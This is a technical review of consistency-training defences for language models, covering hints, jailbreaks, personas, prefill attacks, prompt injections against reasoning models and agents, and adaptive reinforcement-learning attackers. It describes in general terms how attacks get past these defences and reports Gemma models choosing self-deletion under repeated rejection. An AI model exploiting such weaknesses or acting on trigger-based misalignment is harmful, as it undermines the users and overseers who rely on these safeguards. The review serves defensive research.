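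Each method used 4,000 training prompts with hints. The table shows results averaged across Gemma 3 4B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 4B and 8B. The last column comes from a set of opinion questions on which a non-sycophantic model would agree with the user half the time.

| Training | BRR ratio, held-out questions | BRR ratio, MMLU | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
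| BCT | 0.78 | 0.95 | 78% |
| ACT | 0.04 | 0.03 | 80% |
| MLPCT | 0.19 | 0.10 | 84% |
| AttCT | 0.02 | 0.09 | 84% |

The representation losses removed most of the bias and BCT removed little. BCT's lead on the opinion questions comes entirely from Gemma 3 27B, where it reduced agreement from 92% to 46%. On the other four models, agreement averaged 90% before training, 88% after BCT and 79% after ACT.

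This result is very different from the near tie that Irpan and colleagues found. The choice of model can't explain the difference, because both teams trained Gemma 3 4B and 27B. In these experiments, BCT left the BRR on MMLU almost unchanged (0.520 to 0.524 on the 4B model, 0.451 to 0.413 on the 27B model).

Too little training is the most likely cause. Irpan's experiment tuned the learning rate for each method, but the design tests of MLPCT and AttCT used a fixed rate of 0.000003. If BCT ran at a similar rate, the model may have had little chance to learn. BCT worked completely in the persona experiment below, where the peak rate was more than 60 times higher.

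Follow-up work suggests that these fixes are narrower than a ratio near zero implies. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching on the same data. All four methods reduced the influence of hints, and correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is more consistent with a model ignoring hints than with one that has learned to contradict them. Hints came before the answer options in training, and the effect was usually much smaller when they came after. Rate matching on Llama depended least on hint position.

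### Jailbreaks

For the jailbreak training, Gautam and colleagues started with 400 harmful requests, each disguised in four ways. They filtered them as in the earlier Google experiment, which left 65 to 175 per model. They tested on 100 prompts from each of three collections. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on ClearHarm, which the Google experiment also used.

| Model | Before | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
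|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 61% | 52% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 51% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 27% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 8% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 34% | 36% | 30% |

With 100 prompts, each figure is uncertain by up to ten points either way. AttCT roughly halved the ASR on both Gemma models, a drop well beyond that margin. But it raised the ASR by about 20 points on all three collections for Qwen3 4B, which had previously refused almost everything. After AttCT, all five models had an ASR between 23% and 31% on ClearHarm, regardless of where they had started. On the collection drawn from WildJailbreak, no method lowered the average ASR.

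The summary of results also lists jailbreak figures for ACT, but these are probably a copying error. They are identical to BCT's on all three collections, and according to the appendix, the jailbreak tests did not include ACT. Only the AttCT results therefore support the paper's claim that representation losses excel on jailbreaks.

BCT's failure is again hard to reconcile with the Google experiment, where BCT stopped well over half of the successful ClearHarm attacks on both Gemma 3 models. That experiment had at least 830 training pairs per model, whereas the 175 requests here, each in four disguises, could give at most 700.

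### Personas built from facts

A list of harmless facts about someone's birthplace, hobbies and family can lead a model to answer as that person, even without instructions to. The persona test puts up to 32 such facts before questions about the model's identity and values. It covers 24 harmful personas, mostly dictators and fictional villains, and 20 benign ones such as Marie Curie. A judge model labels whether the tested model has adopted the persona and scores its values from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned. Training used 200 pairs, all built from the Hitler persona.

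| Training | Harmful personas adopted | Alignment, harmful | Benign personas adopted | Alignment, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |

BCT gave the same perfect scores when the training persona was Gandhi, so the model had learned not to adopt any persona from background facts. That would also make it worse at harmless role-play set up this way.

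MLPCT's score on benign personas drops from 90 to 60, and the individual scores are oddly uniform. The model scores exactly 60 on each of the 20 benign personas and exactly 100 on each of the 24 harmful ones. A model that ignored the facts would score the same on both groups. The uniform 60 suggests that the model gave one stock answer to the benign biographies and that the judge marked it down every time.

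Gautam and colleagues suggest that ACT mainly blocks personas with an explicit ideology, since it eliminated adoption of the Hitler and Saddam Hussein personas but not the Attila persona. Each persona's adoption rate is based on only six answers, so this pattern may be due to chance. The main text and the appendix also appear to differ on which Gemma model was tested. The appendix, which has the detailed results, lists Gemma 2 27B.

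### Hostile text at the start of the answer

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. This leaves the states over the prompt unchanged, so losses that compare those states have no difference to reduce. The test measures how much the attack raises compliance with 50 harmful requests.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 points | 36 points |
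| ACT | 50 points | 80 points |
| AttCT | 46 points | 36 points |
| BCT | 0 points | 0 points |
| MLPCT and BCT | 0 points | 0 points |

The summary of results credits MLPCT with a score of zero, but that run included BCT.

"BCT" also means something different in this experiment. The loss uses KL divergence to pull the trained model's next-token distribution at every position of the attacker's opening toward the reference model's distribution over the first answer token on the clean prompt. A small supervised term also trains the model on written refusals. The success shows that an output loss works when it covers the positions in a compliant opening. Standard BCT never trains on such openings, so this result gives no reason to expect the same from it.

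The attack's effect on Gemma more than doubled after ACT, which is puzzling because a loss without a signal should leave the model unchanged. One possible cause is that AdamW rescaled the updates and so turned tiny rounding errors into real changes to the weights.

### Repeated rejection

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) found that Gemma and Gemini models write replies that sound distressed when a user keeps rejecting their answers. The rate was 35% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and below 1% for every model from other families. DPO on 280 pairs of answers cut Gemma's rate to 0.3%.

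Gautam and colleagues extended the test to 20 turns with Gemma 3 27B. After each answer, the user said in a neutral tone that it was wrong, even if it was right. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 10 for frustration, with 5 or more counting as high distress. The system prompt also gave the model a command to end the conversation by "deleting" itself. One control model was trained on general instructions with no consistency loss.

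| Measure | Untrained | Control | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High distress at turn 20, everyday requests | 62% | 78% | 0% | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| High distress at turn 20, puzzles | 89% | 47% | 0% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| Self-deletion, everyday requests | 42% | 18% | 2% | 45% | 37% | 32% |
| Self-deletion, puzzles | 47% | 9% | 0% | 39% | 43% | 36% |
| Average score, puzzles | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.54 | 5.31 | 6.11 | 5.87 |

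BCT almost eliminated the behaviour. The training targets were the model's own answers to the question alone, though another model rewrote some of them in a calmer tone.

The representation losses had mixed effects, so the paper overstates the case when it describes them as making the model worse throughout. They raised high distress on everyday requests and the average score on puzzles, but self-deletion fell in five of six comparisons and high distress on puzzles hardly changed. The control also got worse on everyday requests, so fine-tuning in general may account for part of the increase there.

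The representation losses probably failed because they had no suitable tokens to match. The clean prompt is just the question, while the perturbed prompt is a long conversation that begins with that question. The question's states are therefore the same in both, and matching them would teach the model nothing. So the researchers also matched the latest answer and the latest rejection, which have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues had seen training go wrong when they matched every position.

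Gautam and colleagues add that only a few directions in the hidden states represent frustration, while these losses act on all directions equally. This explanation is weaker because the losses also act on all directions for hints, where they worked. A loss that compared hidden states while the model read the same calm answer after both prompts would avoid the alignment problem.

Changing the conversation instead of the model helped only briefly. Shah reports in *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion* that high scores returned within five to seven turns after the researchers rewrote the model's earlier replies in calm language. Wording rejections encouragingly cut self-deletion on puzzles to about a quarter, but conversations that reached turn 20 scored higher than they did with neutral rejections.

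The problem may be specific to older models. Dhoot and Shah, in *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, found much lower scores for Gemma 4, which never used the deletion command.

### A trigger left by earlier training

Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as reckless sports advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Inoculation prompting limits this by including a system prompt that describes the bad trait during training. The model then associates the misbehaviour with the prompt and mostly behaves well without it. But the same prompt, or a similar one, can bring the misbehaviour back, a problem known as conditional misalignment.

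Gautam and Shah treat the system prompt as the perturbation in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*. They sampled 200 answers from the inoculated model without the prompt, then used BCT to train the model to give those answers with the prompt. On the sports data, the rate of misaligned answers under the prompt fell from 29–40% to near zero on three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B). Further training on 200 general instructions reduced the rate only partially. A closer control would have used the same 200 answers without the prompt.

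The fix also worked on prompts outside the training data. After the sports training, paraphrases and indirect versions of the trigger produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. The maximums were 4% with medical data and 2% with financial data, except for one generic prompt telling the model to be evil. BCT was the only consistency loss tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether a representation loss would work as well.

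### Transfer between perturbations

Training against one perturbation might help or harm a model's response to another. In *Two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" three of their strongest runs to test this, all on Gemma 3 27B. The table gives their published figures.

| Training | Hints, BRR ratio | Jailbreaks, ASR | Rejection, average score | Prefill, added compliance |
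|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on hints | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on rejection | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The most alarming result in Gautam and colleagues' table, a rise in jailbreak ASR from 0.49 to 0.87 after BCT on rejection, is most likely a mislabelled refusal rate. The paper's appendix gives 0.87 as the share of ClearHarm attacks that this model *refused*, up from 0.49, and Shah reports the same. If so, the training made the model safer, and there was no rise in ASR for Gautam and colleagues to explain. They attribute it to the model learning to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. The control refused 65% of the attacks, so roughly 40% of the gain in refusals came from fine-tuning in general.

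BCT on jailbreaks apparently cut the hint ratio from 1.00 to 0.42. The proposed explanation is that the model learned a more stable refusal, but its jailbreak ASR did not fall. The 0.42 may also be a rate mislabeled as a ratio. For MLPCT on the same model, the appendix gives a BRR of 0.267 before training and 0.039 after, a ratio of 0.15, but the table lists 0.04. If that column lists rates, 0.42 would be an increase from 0.267.

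Transfer to personas depended on whether the facts came before or after the question. After BCT on rejection, average alignment rose from 53 to 63 when the facts came first, but fell from 78 to 48 when they came after the question. Shah had earlier reported no significant change when the facts came after. These results are not reliable enough to predict how training on one perturbation will affect another.

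### A rule for choosing the loss

Gautam and colleagues recommend representation losses when added text causes the failure and the matched tokens have clean counterparts, and output losses when the failure develops over the whole response. The table shows how this rule applies to their results.

| Perturbation | Loss the rule favours | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | Representation | Representation |
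| Jailbreaks | Representation | AttCT on three of five models (ClearHarm) |
| Persona facts before the question | Representation | BCT |
| Prefill attacks | Output | BCT |
| Repeated rejection | Output | BCT |
| Trigger prompt | Representation | Only BCT tested |

The paper places persona facts among the failures that develop over the response. But the facts are text added before an unchanged question, like many hints, so the classification seems to be based on the result. The jailbreak results from Google's models also contradict the rule, since BCT beat ACT on all five.

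The evidence better supports a narrower rule: a representation loss on the prompt can work only if the matched tokens include some that come after the perturbation and have true counterparts in the clean prompt. Prefill attacks and repeated rejection provide no such tokens, and the loss fails on both. Even when such tokens exist, the loss may perform worse than BCT.

### Mixing and chaining losses

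For each of three models, Gautam and colleagues also combined the two losses that worked best on hints, either alternating between them or training with one after the other. No combination clearly beat the better single loss, but the single losses had already brought the BRR close to zero, leaving little room for improvement. On the opinion questions, where there was room, adding a second loss to ACT raised Qwen3 4B's agreement with the user from 74% to 81–82%.

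The experiment paired only representation losses with each other, so it does not show whether an output loss and a representation loss would complement each other on hints. For prefill attacks, adding MLPCT to BCT left the attack's effect at zero and MMLU accuracy nearly the same (59.2% against 58.6%).

### The cost in general ability

According to the main text, every model stayed within 0.02% of its original performance. This probably means 0.02 as a fraction, or two percentage points, which fits the hint experiments, where MMLU accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.6 points. Accuracy fell further in some other runs. After training on repeated rejection, Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 points with BCT and about four with each representation loss, though the control lost nearly as much as the models trained with representation losses. Training Llama with ACT against prefill attacks lowered its accuracy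 from 59.4% to 50.6%.

A second check used arithmetic, common-sense and factual questions. For the two Gemma models, all 16 combinations of loss and training data gave the same average score as the untrained model to three decimal places. Training that changed the models' response to hints so much should have altered at least a few of 1,500 answers. The evaluation may have run without the trained LoRA corrections, in which case it doesn't show whether they made the models less accurate.

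## Tests on reasoning models with adaptive attackers

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it replies, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long. BCT has to train the model on the whole chain, while ACT matches representations only on the prompt. If the request has been fully reworded, ACT matches only about six template tokens, just before the reasoning starts.

Both methods could plausibly fail on reasoning models. These models sometimes identify a request as harmful in their first steps and then gradually reframe it as harmless, and BCT's training answers contain no examples of a model correcting this. ACT doesn't stop the model from attending to the hostile text, and long reasoning gives it thousands more tokens in which to do so.

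In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared the two methods on prompt injections and jailbreaks. They used both fixed attacks and attackers trained against each defended model.

### Why fixed attacks can mislead

Static tests use fixed lists of attacks, usually ones that worked on some earlier model, so a defence can pass without stopping an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to have an ASR near zero, but most had an ASR above 90% against the adapted attacks. For two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions, ASR rose from as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks to over 95%. The adapted attacks defeated all 12 defences, including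 those that, like BCT and ACT, fine-tune a model on simulated attacks.

As with the image classifiers, a failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is secure. One useful check is whether the adaptive attacker does at least as well as the fixed list of attacks, as it should, since it could submit those attacks itself. If it does worse, it has missed known weaknesses.

### Models and training

The five models were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, Phi-4-reasoning from Microsoft, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI and Gemma-4-E4B-it from Google. ACT and BCT used the same prompt pairs for training, and both had a clean anchor.

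The prompt injection data consisted of 500 pairs and 500 harmless prompts for the anchor. In each pair, the perturbed prompt had an unrelated instruction inserted into the text the model was supposed to process. The jailbreak data consisted of about 100 harmful requests, each paired with a rewording meant to get the original model to comply, and 100 harmless prompts.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell matched ACT and BCT more closely on data than on tuning. They adjusted ACT's LoRA settings for each model, looking for the largest change that kept the model's text stable, but used a single recipe for BCT. Some of ACT's advantage could come from this extra tuning.

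### Fixed prompt injections

The static tests used three benchmarks. Open-Prompt-Injection (OPI) has 680 classification examples, AlpacaFarm has 208 general instructions, and SEP has 1,000 examples with the injection at the start, middle or end of the text. Each cell gives the ASR for the original model, ACT and BCT, in that order.

| Model | OPI | AlpacaFarm | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0 / 0.7 / 0.6% | 50.7 / 0.2 / 1.0% | 61.6 / 2.3 / 4.8% |
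| Qwen3-8B | 45.4 / 0.7 / 0.4% | 64.8 / 0.7 / 2.5% | 73.9 / 2.7 / 4.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 56.7 / 16.5 / 13.6% | 90.6 / 34.2 / 17.8% | 96.5 / 31.7 / 45.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.3 / 29.6 / 4.4% | 80.3 / 39.3 / 27.6% | 73.2 / 21.7 / 14.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 24.4 / 0.0 / 0.1% | 76.9 / 2.0 / 3.1% | 73.6 / 3.5 / 7.1% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the attacks on the Qwen and Gemma models. The paper states that ACT tends to be more robust, but ACT had the lower attack success rate (ASR) in only eight of the 15 comparisons, and BCT had the lower average ASR on OPI and AlpacaFarm. BCT's clearest advantage was on GPT-OSS-20B, where it reduced the ASR on OPI to 4.4%, compared with 29.6% for ACT.

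### Injections from a trained attacker

Each attacker was a small language model trained by reinforcement learning on one defended model's responses. The test used 108 AlpacaFarm questions that were not used to train the attackers. An attacker had eight attempts at each question, and an attempt succeeded if the defended model's response began with a particular harmless word.

The table also shows how often the model completed the user's task without obeying the injection in at least one of the eight attempts. The cells again give results for the original model, ACT and BCT.

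| Model | Questions with a successful injection | Questions with the user's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.0 / 63.0 / 80.6% | 44.4 / 67.6 / 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 / 59.3 / 94.4% | 47.2 / 56.5 / 52.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9 / 49.5 / 41.7% | 2.8 / 47.2 / 22.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0 / 37.0 / 57.4% | 39.8 / 39.8 / 68.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0% | 33.3 / 37.0 / 36.1% |

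ACT did better than BCT on both Qwen models and on GPT-OSS-20B. Neither method protected Gemma, although both had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on it. Another table lists attack success rates on Gemma of 96.3% with ACT and 98.1% with BCT, which leads to the same conclusion. Even in ACT's best case, the attacker succeeded on more than a third of the questions.

The static results are success rates for single attempts, while the adaptive results are the share of questions on which at least one of eight attempts worked. The extra attempts explain only part of the increase. After BCT, Qwen3-8B obeyed 2.5% of the fixed AlpacaFarm injections. Eight independent attempts at that rate would succeed on about 18% of questions, but the trained attacker succeeded on 94.4%.

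On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT had the lower ASR, but the confidence intervals overlap. After BCT, the model's accuracy on OPI tasks without any injection fell from 69.6% to 6.7%. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell found BCT settings that avoided this loss, but those settings gave a weaker defence against the adaptive attacker.

The ranking on GPT-OSS-20B reversed between the static and adaptive tests, but the evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks. The adaptive attacker succeeded against ACT on about 35% of all 208 AlpacaFarm questions, including those used to train it. The fixed injections had succeeded in 39.3% of single attempts on the same benchmark, so at least 39% of the questions must have been vulnerable to one or more of them. Unless small scoring differences explain the gap, the trained attacker missed weaknesses that the fixed injections had found. In that case, ACT's true ASR is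 higher than 37.0%, and its lead over BCT could be smaller than 20 points.

ACT also left GPT-OSS-20B less useful under attack. On at least 23% of the questions, the model neither obeyed the injection nor completed the user's task in any of eight attempts. With BCT, the model obeyed more injections but completed the user's task at least once on far more questions.

### Jailbreaks

ACT's advantage is larger on jailbreaks. The static test used one fixed rewording for each of 98 harmful requests. In the adaptive test, a separately trained attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 100 requests. The cells show the attack success rate for the original model, ACT and BCT.

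| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0% | 94 / 1 / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4% | 100 / 0 / 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0% | 100 / 14 / 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3% | 88 / 33 / 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0% | 97 / 0 / 15% |

Under adaptive attack, ACT had a lower ASR than BCT on four models and tied with it on GPT-OSS-20B. On three models, the attacker found almost nothing that worked against ACT. Testing only with fixed jailbreaks would have understated how vulnerable the original GPT-OSS-20B was. It resisted 88% of them, but the trained attacker succeeded on 94% of requests.

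The average attack success rate for Phi-4-reasoning after BCT combines two different rates. The attacker succeeded on 67% of the 15 requests it had practised on and on 6% of the other 85. After ACT, it succeeded on none of the 100. Fifteen requests are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the result matters because real attackers usually practise on the request they care about.

This attacker wasn't always stronger than the fixed list either. On Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, it succeeded on 36% of requests, while the fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 51%. The adaptive result therefore understates BCT's weakness on this model. ACT's near-zero figures were also measured with this attacker, which can miss attacks that work.

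### What the defences cost

The next table gives accuracy on unattacked inputs for the original model, ACT and BCT. OPI accuracy comes from the models trained against injection.

| Model | OPI, injection training | MMLU, injection training | MMLU, jailbreak training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.0 / 68.3 / 78.2% | 60.9 / 58.9 / 59.7% | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 / 80.4 / 78.2% | 80.3 / 76.8 / 78.9% | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3% |
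| Phi-4-reasoning | 69.6 / 66.8 / 6.7% | 75.9 / 73.3 / 58.1% | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.8 / 72.1 / 86.0% | 83.1 / 74.9 / 72.4% | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 90.3 / 89.3 / 89.1% | 69.6 / 67.8 / 68.3% | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2% |

After jailbreak training, ACT lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points and BCT by 0.4 to 2.4. ACT scored lower than BCT on all five models, by 3.4 points on average. After injection training, the two lost similar amounts on most models, but BCT lost 17.8 points on Phi-4-reasoning. ACT's largest losses on OPI were 16.7 points on GPT-OSS-20B and 11.7 on Qwen3-1.7B, so the paper understates ACT's losses when it describes BCT on Phi-4-reasoning as the one exception to preserved utility.

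An MMLU answer counted as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from longer reasoning, though that would also be a drawback for users.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell did not test whether the trained models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The clean anchor used general instructions, which don't reliably prevent such refusals.

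### Comparison with SecAlign

SecAlign is an established defence that uses DPO to train a model to prefer the answer to the user's instruction over the answer to the injected one. BCT is similar but doesn't use a rejected answer. An appendix compares the methods and PromptArmor on Qwen3-8B. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injections before the main model reads the text.

| Defence | OPI ASR | AlpacaFarm ASR | SEP ASR | MMLU accuracy |
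|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 80.4% |
| ACT | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 76.8% |
| BCT | 0.4% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 78.9% |
| SecAlign | 21.1% | 56.5% | 49.9% | 75.6% |
| PromptArmor | 31.0% | 50.2% | 51.8% | 80.6% |

The comparison puts SecAlign at a disadvantage, as the paper acknowledges. SecAlign's developers designed it for models that don't reason first, but here DPO had to compare whole reasoning traces. Its training also left out the harmless prompts that ACT and BCT used. PromptArmor used Qwen3-8B itself as the detector, and a stronger detector would probably catch more attacks. PromptArmor's figures assume that every flagged attack was blocked, so they are the lowest ASR this detector could achieve, although the paper calls them an upper bound.

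SecAlign's approach works much better on a model that answers directly. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) varied the position of the injections and used the model's own answers as training targets. On Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced the ASR from 95.7% to 0.5% on AlpacaFarm and from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. When the targets came from GPT-5 instead, the ASR on SEP was 36.2%. This supports taking targets from the model itself, as all consistency training does.

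But those results come from static attacks. *Heads of Security* (2026) cites an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that reached a success rate of nearly 100% against Llama 3.3 70B defended with SecAlign. The appendix to the ACT paper reports SecAlign results only for static attacks, so it doesn't show how the three training methods rank when the attacker adapts.

### Attacks outside the test

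The trained attackers saw only the defended model's text output. An attacker with the model's weights can also compute gradients, which show how to change a prompt to make the desired response more likely. SecAlign resisted almost all injections from a standard gradient method, but *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking fine-tuned defences of this type with attacks designed around the model's architecture. ACT might be especially vulnerable, because an attacker with the weights could search directly for text that disturbs the few states that ACT matches. Attacks that use the weights are a realistic threat for all five models, because their weights are public.

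The tests also covered only single exchanges without tools. In agents, an injection can stay inactive in the conversation until a later message triggers it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that a SecAlign model which blocked every immediate injection still failed on 11.8% of delayed ones. It is also unknown whether either defence still works after further fine-tuning, which companies often do to adapt an open model to their own product.

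### Why the ranking differs from the Google experiment

In the earlier comparison on Gemma and Gemini, BCT defended better against jailbreaks on every model. The two experiments differ in at least nine ways.

| | Irpan and colleagues | Shah, Brinkmann and Angell |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
| Jailbreak training pairs | 830–1,330 | About 100 |
| Passes over the data | One for BCT | Four to six for most BCT runs, up to 70 for ACT |
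| Tokens matched by ACT | Longest shared suffix, sometimes including the request | About six template tokens |
| Clean anchor | None | 100 harmless prompts |
| Weights trained | Attention parameters | LoRA corrections to attention matrices |
| Choice of final model | Best balance of safety and helpfulness | Lowest validation loss |
| Jailbreak test | Fixed attacks of familiar and new types | Fixed attacks, then an adaptive attacker |
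| Over-refusal | Measured | Not measured |

The adaptive attacker can't be the whole explanation, because ACT already led on the fixed jailbreaks by 18 points on Qwen3-8B and 49 points on Qwen3-1.7B. Reasoning may contribute. BCT trains the model to reason safely and then refuse, so an attack that disrupts the reasoning may also prevent the refusal. An experiment with replaced reasoning traces supports this, but neither team trained the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

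BCT can also be weak under adaptive attack without any reasoning. Han and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of the ACT paper, used a very similar attacker to compare BCT with on-policy training. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which answers directly, the attacker succeeded on 16.9% of requests after BCT and none after on-policy training. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, the figures were 12.0% and 1.2%, and for GPT-OSS-20B both were zero. (The paper's main text gives lower figures for BCT on the Qwen models, 12% and 4%.)

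On-policy training matches outputs, so these results suggest that BCT's weakness comes at least partly from its fixed answers rather than from matching outputs as such. However, on-policy training reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 80.8% to 59.2%, about as much as BCT did.

The clean anchor probably also matters. Han and colleagues don't describe an anchor, and their BCT jailbreak training nearly destroyed GPT-OSS-20B's general ability. With an anchor of 100 harmless prompts, BCT lowered the same model's MMLU score by only 2.4 points. The two teams used different tests of ability, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

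Another possible explanation is that each team trained one method harder than the other. On Google's models, BCT blocked more jailbreaks but also caused more refusals of harmless requests. On the reasoning models, ACT was trained for many more passes over the data, with settings chosen to make the largest stable change. It usually blocked more jailbreaks but also lost more MMLU accuracy. Neither team compared the methods at equal clean accuracy and equal over-refusal, which would test this explanation.

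## Experiments that match the whole next-token distribution

BCT damaged GPT-OSS-20B's general ability even though the model was training on its own answers. One possible reason is that a sampled answer keeps changing a model even where the perturbation has done no harm. Let $q$ be the reference model's distribution on the clean prompt, $p$ the trained model's on the perturbed prompt, and $y$ the sampled token. The gradients with respect to the logit of token $v$ are

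$$\text{sampled answer: } p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y], \qquad \text{forward KL: } p_v - q_v$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other. Suppose that both models give A 60%, B 38% and C 2%, so there is nothing to correct. Forward KL then has no gradient. If the sampled token is A, though, the cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.40 for A and 0.38 for B, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. Over many samples these pushes cancel out, but BCT usually has one answer per prompt and may train on it several times.

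Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Erase the Injected Region* that, at the start of training, their loss puts no direct pressure on positions where the injection doesn't affect the model's prediction. Those predictions can still shift later, because every position uses the same weights.

### An agent trained on its own runs

RAISED applies forward KL to agents that use software tools. A frozen copy of the model generates a small task with some starting data, three to six working tools, a user request and an automatic success check. It then attempts the task, and Dhouib and colleagues keep the run only if it passes the check. Finally, the frozen model writes injections for some of the tool outputs without seeing the user's request. This yields 10,000 runs per model. The student receives the injected version of a run half the time, but its target always comes from the clean version.

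The researchers trained Gemma-4-12B on 5,000 runs with each of three losses. To measure drift on harmless inputs, they gave each trained model 500 ordinary questions that the original model had answered correctly, then compared its next-token distributions with the original model's along the original model's answers.

| Loss | Forward KL from the original | Reverse KL from the original |
|---|---|---|
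| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Forward KL (RAISED) | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model 44 times as far in forward KL as RAISED's loss did, and DPO moved it 29 times as far. Doubling the training data increased all three distances, but the one for RAISED's loss was still only 0.0016. Dhouib and colleagues don't claim that this drift causes the loss of utility seen in defended models.

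The factor of 44 probably overstates the difference between RAISED and BCT. BCT's targets come from the model itself, but the paper doesn't identify who wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning. The test also measures the same kind of divergence that RAISED minimises, though on different inputs.

### Results against injected instructions

The main tests were AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and travel booking, and AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The baseline was SecAlign++, the DPO recipe behind Meta-SecAlign. Each cell gives three percentages: user tasks completed without an attack, user tasks completed under attack, and the attack success rate (ASR).

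| Model | Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 84.5 / 64.0 / 39.5 | 61.7 / 55.5 / 53.4 |
| | SecAlign++ | 77.3 / 74.8 / 1.1 | 45.6 / 46.2 / 1.0 |
| | RAISED | 83.5 / 80.5 / 1.0 | 60.0 / 55.5 / 1.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | None | 48.5 / 39.9 / 11.7 | 25.0 / 19.6 / 17.6 |
| | SecAlign++ | 50.2 / 47.7 / 4.0 | 22.2 / 20.7 / 7.8 |
| | RAISED | 50.2 / 46.4 / 0.5 | 25.0 / 25.4 / 1.9 |
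| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 88.7 / 80.0 / 5.8 | 66.7 / 64.8 / 4.2 |
| | SecAlign++ | 88.7 / 84.2 / 1.9 | 70.0 / 67.0 / 1.5 |
| | RAISED | 87.3 / 84.1 / 0.9 | 68.3 / 65.1 / 0.1 |

On AgentDojo, RAISED reduced the attack success rate against Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised Gemma's completion rate under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. Without attacks, the completion rate fell by one point with RAISED and by seven points with SecAlign++, which stopped as many attacks.

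Both methods were largely unnecessary for Qwen, because a prompt that marked tool outputs and told the model not to obey instructions inside them lowered its ASR to 0.9% on AgentDojo and 0.5% on AgentDyn. Qwen also completed more tasks with this prompt than after RAISED. The same prompt slightly raised Gemma's ASR.

RAISED had little effect on general ability. Gemma scored 75.1% on MMLU before training and 75.2% after. With twice the training, SecAlign++ lowered Nemotron's attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.7%, close to RAISED's 0.5%, but Nemotron's score on a test of short Python programs fell from 67.8% to 13.4%. After RAISED, Nemotron scored 66.2% on the same test.

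### Agents that stop acting on tool output

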